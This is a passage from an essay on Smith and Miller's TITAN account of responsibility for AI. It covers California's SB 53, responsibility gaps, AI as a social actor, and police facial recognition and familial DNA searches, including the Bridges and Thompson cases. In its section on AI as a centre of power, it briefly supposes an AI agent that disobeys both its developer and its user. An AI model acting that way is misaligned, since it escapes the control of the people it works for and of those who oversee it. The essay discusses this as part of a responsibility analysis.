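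SB 53 places nearly all its duties on TITAN's producers. Users have none, though members of the public can report incidents. The government receives information and can seek penalties, but does not approve models before release. The act protects employees who work on safety risks and report a serious danger. This protection fits Smith and Miller's view that responsibility belongs to individuals, because it helps an engineer act on her share of the responsibility when her managers will not.

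The act gives ethicists and professional standards bodies no comparable role. Illinois went further in July 2026 with its own frontier law, SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Outside auditors do some of the work that standards bodies would do under TITAN, but they check a company's conduct and do not decide what its technology is for.

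The larger difference is that California's duties concern the harm a model might do, whereas TITAN also concerns the good it serves. Legislators can agree that nobody should help build a biological weapon without agreeing on the purpose of a chatbot. A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 and still sell a model that makes schools worse at teaching.

### Gaps in responsibility and diluted blame

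Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when an AI system makes an important decision and nobody is morally responsible for the outcome. Some hope that a group can be responsible even if no individual is. Isaac Taylor argues in a 2024 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* that existing models of collective responsibility are of limited use, because some do not apply to AI and others do not remove the problems of having nobody responsible.

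TITAN is open to this objection because people share responsibility for an end they have in common, and nobody in a screening programme aims to miss a cancer. Smith and Miller would have to look for a joint omission. Perhaps the company and the hospital each knew that the system needed testing on the hospital's own scanners, and neither tested it. Then both are responsible and there is no gap in responsibility. If everybody took proper care, they are like the fingerprint expert with the wrong sample, and it is right that nobody is to blame. The patient may still need compensation, which the law can provide without finding anyone morally at fault.

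*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that responsibility gaps in AI come down either to the problem of many hands or to the question of whether groups can themselves be responsible. The problem of many hands is that so many people contribute to an outcome that it is very hard to trace responsibility to any of them. The gap is real when somebody was careless but nobody can find out who. Smith and Miller have to deal with the problem of many hands because they assign collective responsibility to individuals.

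It also makes blame easier to avoid. If a thousand people helped to build a model, each can blame the other 999. The example of the six attackers shows that sharing responsibility need not reduce it, but Smith and Miller think each person's share of responsibility for knowledge-based work is almost always partial. Their more practical answer is that many collective responsibilities are also institutional ones, which define particular roles. A hospital can name the doctor who must suspend a faulty system, and a company can name the manager who must approve a release. TITAN supports such appointments, but the article does not say who should make them or which decisions they should cover.

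### AI as a centre of power

TITAN treats AI as something that people make and institutions use. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues believe that some advanced systems have become actors in society alongside people, states and enterprises. On their definition, a system is an actor if others treat its outputs as decisions, must adapt their behaviour to it and cannot easily bypass or override it. One of their examples is a fraud-detection algorithm that leads a bank to freeze an account. They do not claim that such a system is conscious or a person, but they think AI policy should recognise its power, much as the law treats companies as actors without assuming that they have souls.

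Smith and Miller can accept much of this, since they already say that technology partly constitutes institutions and shapes how they deal with the public. They need only deny that power brings moral responsibility. Porter and colleagues support them, holding that an AI system can cause harm and have tasks but cannot have moral duties, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The bank's managers decided to let the algorithm freeze accounts, and they can require a person to check its decisions. If regulators counted the algorithm as a responsible party, the managers could blame it instead.

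This reply is weaker when people can no longer easily override the system. As Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out, organisations redesign their procedures around AI until removing it would be very disruptive. A hospital that had cut its radiologists by half could not immediately go back to having two of them read each scan. An AI agent that disobeys both its developer and its user is harder still to fit into TITAN, because what it does is not part of any joint action that people intended. Those who built and released it may still be responsible for the result. But a regulator would also have to find out what the agent could do without them, because asking only what they meant it to do would miss the danger.

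## Police use of facial recognition and DNA

Police forces have a more definite purpose than general-purpose AI models. In the TITAN article, Smith and Miller write that a principal purpose of law enforcement agencies should be to secure citizens' "legally enshrined moral rights", meaning moral rights that the law also protects, such as the rights to life and property. Privacy is usually another such right, so the same purpose gives police reason both to catch burglars and to avoid watching every household.

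The 2023 article mentions policing only in passing. Smith and Miller discussed it in detail in two works from before TITAN. In *The ethical application of biometric facial recognition technology* (2021), they examined how the law should control face matching. They revised that analysis in a book published the same year and added chapters on fingerprints and DNA.

Facial recognition software converts a photograph into a digital template that records the position of a person's facial features. It compares two templates and scores how likely they are to show the same person, and the developer decides how high a score counts as a match. One-to-one matching checks whether people are who they claim to be, as when an airport gate compares a traveller with her passport photograph. One-to-many matching searches a database for an unknown person. Live facial recognition is also a search, in which a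 street camera captures every passing face and the software compares it with a watchlist of people the police want to find.

### Privacy, security and power

Smith and Miller define privacy as a right to exclude others from a private sphere. This sphere covers information about a person and observation of what they do. They connect privacy to autonomy, because deciding who may enter that sphere is part of running one's own life. People also need privacy to carry out their plans. A politician's rivals could frustrate her plans if they could track whom she met, and cameras in voting booths would destroy the secret ballot.

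Faces are a difficult case for this account because people show them to everyone. Smith and Miller reply in the book that a right to control images of one's face need not include a right to stop others seeing it. When two people meet, each sees the other, and both have some choice about the company they keep. Someone whose picture circulates online has no such control over who sees it. Smith and Miller conclude that a person has no right to go unobserved in public but "arguably" has a right not to be photographed there. Their argument probably doesn't need a right that broad. A tourist's snapshot of a crowded square does little harm to the people in it, but software that can name each of them could do a great deal of harm.

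Smith and Miller reject a simple trade-off between one person's privacy and the community's security. One reason is that they think security includes individual rights, notably the right to life, as well as institutional goods such as law and order. Another is that a gain in security can also be a gain in autonomy. If the police keep the DNA of serious offenders, a small number of people lose some control over their data, but others may escape rape or violent assault, which are attacks on autonomy. Facial recognition can also both protect and threaten privacy and security. A face scan can keep strangers out of medical records, but a criminal who steals the stored facial template can use it for identity theft.

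Smith and Miller weigh rights against each other. They call the right to life "weightier" than privacy, look for the point where privacy and security balance, and refer to a trade-off in the TITAN article. The most consistent reading is that regulators have to compare particular rights in particular circumstances, because the same loss of privacy does not always produce the same gain in security.

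The number of people under surveillance also matters, because a state that can identify and follow everybody gains a power over its citizens that it does not get from watching one suspect. Smith and Miller's example is China's surveillance of the Uighurs. They therefore think a low-level terrorist threat might not justify a database of every citizen's face, even though one life outweighs one person's privacy.

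### Three pairs of cases

Smith and Miller think that police who use facial recognition under a warrant to investigate a murder are clearly justified, while intrusive surveillance of a suspected petty thief might not be. The book explains the difference by two principles: necessity, which requires that no less invasive method would work, and proportionality, which requires that the intrusion not be excessive for the crime. It defines a serious crime as one punishable by three or more years in prison and gives shoplifting as an example of a lesser one. But the maximum sentence for theft in England and Wales is seven years, so a rule based on maximum sentences would treat much ordinary theft as serious.

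Smith and Miller would let police search passport photographs to solve a murder but not to identify protesters at a political rally. Both searches use the same photographs and software, so the rule depends on someone recording the purpose of each search and checking it afterwards. The cases can also overlap. If police use a live camera to look for a murder suspect at a rally, it will scan all the protesters, and some of them may stay at home next time.

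The protest search is an example of function creep, the use of data beyond the purpose that justified collecting it. Smith and Miller are not consistent about where function creep begins. Both 2021 works say that passport and licence photographs arguably ought to be available for wider law enforcement, and that a national database for serious crimes "may be acceptable". But the book's chapter on faces concludes that building national databases from those same photographs is "morally unacceptable function creep". Perhaps they would allow individual searches with a warrant but not a permanent police database built from passport photographs, though they do not say so.

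Smith and Miller contrast a national database for serious crimes with the service of Clearview AI, an American company that had copied more than three billion facial images from social media and other websites by 2020. Police could upload a picture of an unknown person and search all of these images. Smith and Miller call it clearly unacceptable to use billions of social media images to detect and deter minor offences. The two cases differ in both the source of the images and the seriousness of the crime, so the comparison does not settle whether detectives may use Clearview to find a murderer. Since Smith and Miller believe people have a right to control images of their faces, they would at least need a stronger justification for this than for searching photographs of convicted offenders.

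### Conditions and consent

The 2021 article ends with conditions for acceptable use. The police must show that a system serves a specific security or safety purpose efficiently and effectively, and general appeals to community safety are not enough. There must be public debate and legislation, and the courts must be able to review how the police use the system. Citizens should also be well informed and have consented to its use for that purpose.

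Consent is the hardest condition to apply to live scanning. In its chapter on fingerprints, the book defines "strong consent" as the intentional and reasonably well-informed choice of a rational adult who is free to refuse, and who would not unjustly lose an essential good or service by refusing. A commuter who has to pass a police camera to reach the station does not have that choice, even if a sign discloses the scan. Some of the people scanned will also be children, whom the definition excludes. The police could offer a route around the cameras, but wanted people would use it to avoid being scanned.

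The condition makes more sense if it refers to citizens collectively. The book supports this reading when it says governments should not establish facial recognition databases without "the consent of the citizenry". But collective consent adds little to the demand for public debate and legislation, and a majority might accept cameras that mostly scan a minority. Individuals would then have to rely on the courts and the principle of proportionality for the protection that personal consent gives them elsewhere.

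### The Bridges case

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, took South Wales Police to court after being near two of its live facial recognition deployments in Cardiff, one in a shopping street in December 2017 and the other at a defence exhibition in March 2018. He was not on a watchlist. The force used the system about 50 times between May 2017 and April 2019, usually with 400 to 800 people on the watchlist, and may have scanned around 500,000 faces. The software automatically deleted faces that did not match.

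In September 2019 the High Court ruled for the police. It accepted that the system interfered with Bridges's privacy but held that existing law governed the system adequately and that the interference was justified. The judges thought the system no more intrusive than ordinary street cameras, and contrasted it with entering a home or taking fingerprints, which involve physical intrusion. The book contains a good reply, which is that someone who uses a long-range camera to photograph a woman in her shower violates her privacy without touching her or entering her house.

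Bridges appealed, and in August 2020 he won on three of his five grounds. In *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It found the force's data protection assessment deficient because it assumed that the system did not infringe the right to privacy. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, though the judges noted no clear evidence that it was. Tomlinson (2020), in *Case Law, R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable*, called this the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

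Bridges lost on proportionality. The court weighed the benefits of the system, which it thought potentially great, against the effect on him, which it thought minor. Smith and Miller's argument about mass surveillance implies that the effect on Bridges alone was not enough to decide whether the deployments were proportionate. A scan that barely affects one man may still matter when the police repeat it half a million times, because of the power this gives them. The argument doesn't prove that the deployments were disproportionate, especially since the software deleted nearly all the faces.

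Smith and Miller's article appeared in April 2021, eight months after the appeal, but reports only the 2019 ruling, so a reader would think that the police had won. The journal published a correction in July 2021, Smith and Miller's *Correction to* (2021), but it only added Miller as a second corresponding author. The book reports the appeal and the court's concerns about who could be put on a watchlist and where the technology could be used, but omits the ruling on proportionality. Both works say that the force was "arguably" trying to match faces with people suspected of crimes such as terrorism. Its watchlists were much broader and could include vulnerable people and people of "possible interest" for intelligence, whom Smith and Miller's argument about serious crime does not cover.

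### Britain in 2026

London's Metropolitan Police adopted a new policy in September 2024 that addresses the two questions about discretion. It allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in protective security operations such as those at major events, and where intelligence suggests that a particular wanted person will be present. Shaun Thompson, a community worker, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, argued that the policy still gave officers too much discretion. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the software had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints.

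The court dismissed their claim in April 2026. According to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), the policy has clear rules about watchlists and locations, and senior officers must authorise each deployment and consider whether it would deter lawful protest. But the claimants had not argued that the policy was disproportionate, and the judges stressed that they were not assessing the technology's merits as a policing tool. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, observes that the challenge was framed narrowly and so left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the ruling that an appeal would follow.

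The police have since published results from a trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026), and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) says the trial ran from October 2025 to March 2026 and those arrested included suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. Overall crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The arrests are good evidence that the cameras find wanted people. The fall in crime is weaker evidence that they reduce crime, because without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall they caused.

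At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching court orders or registration rules. Smith and Miller accept that a pattern of past offending can justify monitoring someone. They would still ask whether seven arrests justified stopping the other 79 people and scanning the rest of the crowd.

In November 2026 the government announced plans for a specific law on police facial recognition, a code of practice, and an independent watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. These plans meet much of Smith and Miller's demand for legislation and accountability. However, the law would allow deployments where officers believe that wanted people "could be present", which might be almost anywhere in a large city. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response*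 (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plans but asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality, and who will decide whether each application works and is acceptable. When the commissioner published the statement on 17 November, the government had not yet put its Police Reform Bill before Parliament.

The wider framework will also cover other public bodies, according to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026). Facial recognition is already spreading beyond criminal investigation. The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026) describes official documents on live scanning for administrative immigration enforcement. The campaign group the3million warned that errors in immigration records could lead officers to stop the wrong people.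 Smith and Miller accept biometric checks for border control, but scanning a city street to find people who may have committed no crime needs its own justification, which the arrest of rape suspects in Croydon does not provide.

### Australia

Australian governments at first expanded face matching with little public debate. New South Wales made driving licence photographs searchable in 2009 and let police obtain them without a warrant in 2015, both times through regulations rather than an act of parliament. The federal government then proposed a national system that would have covered about 20 million people, or 80% of the population. A parliamentary committee found that the 2019 bill for this system provided too little oversight, and the bill did not pass.

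In December 2023 the federal parliament passed a narrower law, the Identity Verification Services Act. It allows agencies and businesses to check one-to-one that a person matches an identity document, normally with the person's consent. It permits one-to-many searches through the national service only to protect people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers. The act is close to what Smith and Miller recommended, but it does not regulate how police search their own collections of photographs or scan crowds. General privacy law provides some limits. In 2021 the national privacy regulator found that Clearview had unlawfully collected Australians' images, and that the Australian Federal Police had broken privacy rules when its officers tried the service.

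### The case for a ban

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger argued in a 2018 essay, *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, that governments should ban the technology altogether. They think people behave differently when they suspect a camera can identify them, so the technology does harm even if nobody misuses the data. They also expect ordinary regulation to fail, because each useful application makes the next one easier to introduce.

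Smith and Miller would probably reply that the harm depends on the use. A detective who compares one photograph from a murder scene with pictures of convicted offenders does not make a crowd of protesters anxious, and a total ban would prevent that search too. They could also point out that they already oppose the general monitoring of ordinary citizens. This is a good answer about searches after a crime but a less convincing one about live cameras, because Smith and Miller warn that powers introduced against terrorism can spread to serious crime and then to crime in general. If legislators cannot prevent that spread, a ban on live scanning would be easier to enforce than a rule about what it may be used for.

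### DNA and the rights of relatives

Police DNA profiles record the number of repeated sequences at certain sites in a person's genome, which identifies the person but reveals nothing about their health. In 2021 the national databases held more than 18.5 million profiles in the United States, 6.6 million in the United Kingdom and 1.2 million in Australia. Ancestry and health-testing companies hold much more detailed data on more than 26 million people, by the book's count. If a suspect is not in the police database, detectives can search some of these collections for distant relatives and work through family trees to identify the suspect. American investigators reportedly used the website GEDmatch this way to find Joseph DeAngelo, a former police officer who had committed 13 murders. They traced a family tree back to the 1880s and confirmed the match with DNA from his rubbish.

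The customer who supplied the sample may have consented, but the relatives did not. Smith and Miller therefore argue that relatives have a joint right to control their genomic data, somewhat like the right of three co-authors to be named on their book. A woman who gives her DNA to the police also gives them part of her brother's. In their view, she may not have the right to decide this alone, and perhaps all or most of her relatives would have to agree. They call the right "qualified" because relatives' genomes overlap but are not identical.

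This would be very hard to put into practice, since the book estimates that a search can reach about 100 relatives of each customer, as distant as fourth cousins. The overlap may not justify a joint right either. The police stopped Thompson because he resembled his brother, but few people would conclude that brothers need each other's permission to share photographs of themselves. The law can protect relatives from unfair suspicion without giving each of them a veto.

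Smith and Miller allow exceptions to relatives' joint right. Someone who wants to know about a hereditary disease may take a test without asking the family. In a serious criminal case, relatives have a collective moral responsibility to help the police, because everybody benefits from security and should share the burden of providing it. This responsibility may override their joint right in a murder investigation. The responsibility applies only case by case, and the police should destroy the relatives' data when the investigation and trial are over. The joint right therefore seldom prevents a search for a murderer, and in practice it mainly stops the police from treating a customer's agreement with a testing company as permission from the whole family.

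The European Court of Human Rights has set similar limits on what the police may keep. In 2008 it ruled that Britain could not indiscriminately keep the DNA of people who had been suspected but not convicted of offences. In 2020 it ruled against keeping a convicted man's DNA, fingerprints and photograph indefinitely without considering the seriousness of his offence or giving him a real chance of review.

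Smith and Miller do not extend the duty to help the police to a database of everyone's DNA, even though one might solve more crimes with little burden on each person. Their argument about the power of the state explains why. But limiting the size of a database may not be enough. The book cites research predicting that detailed genomic data on only 2% of a population could let investigators identify everyone in that population through relatives. A law against universal databases would therefore also have to restrict searches for relatives in existing databases.
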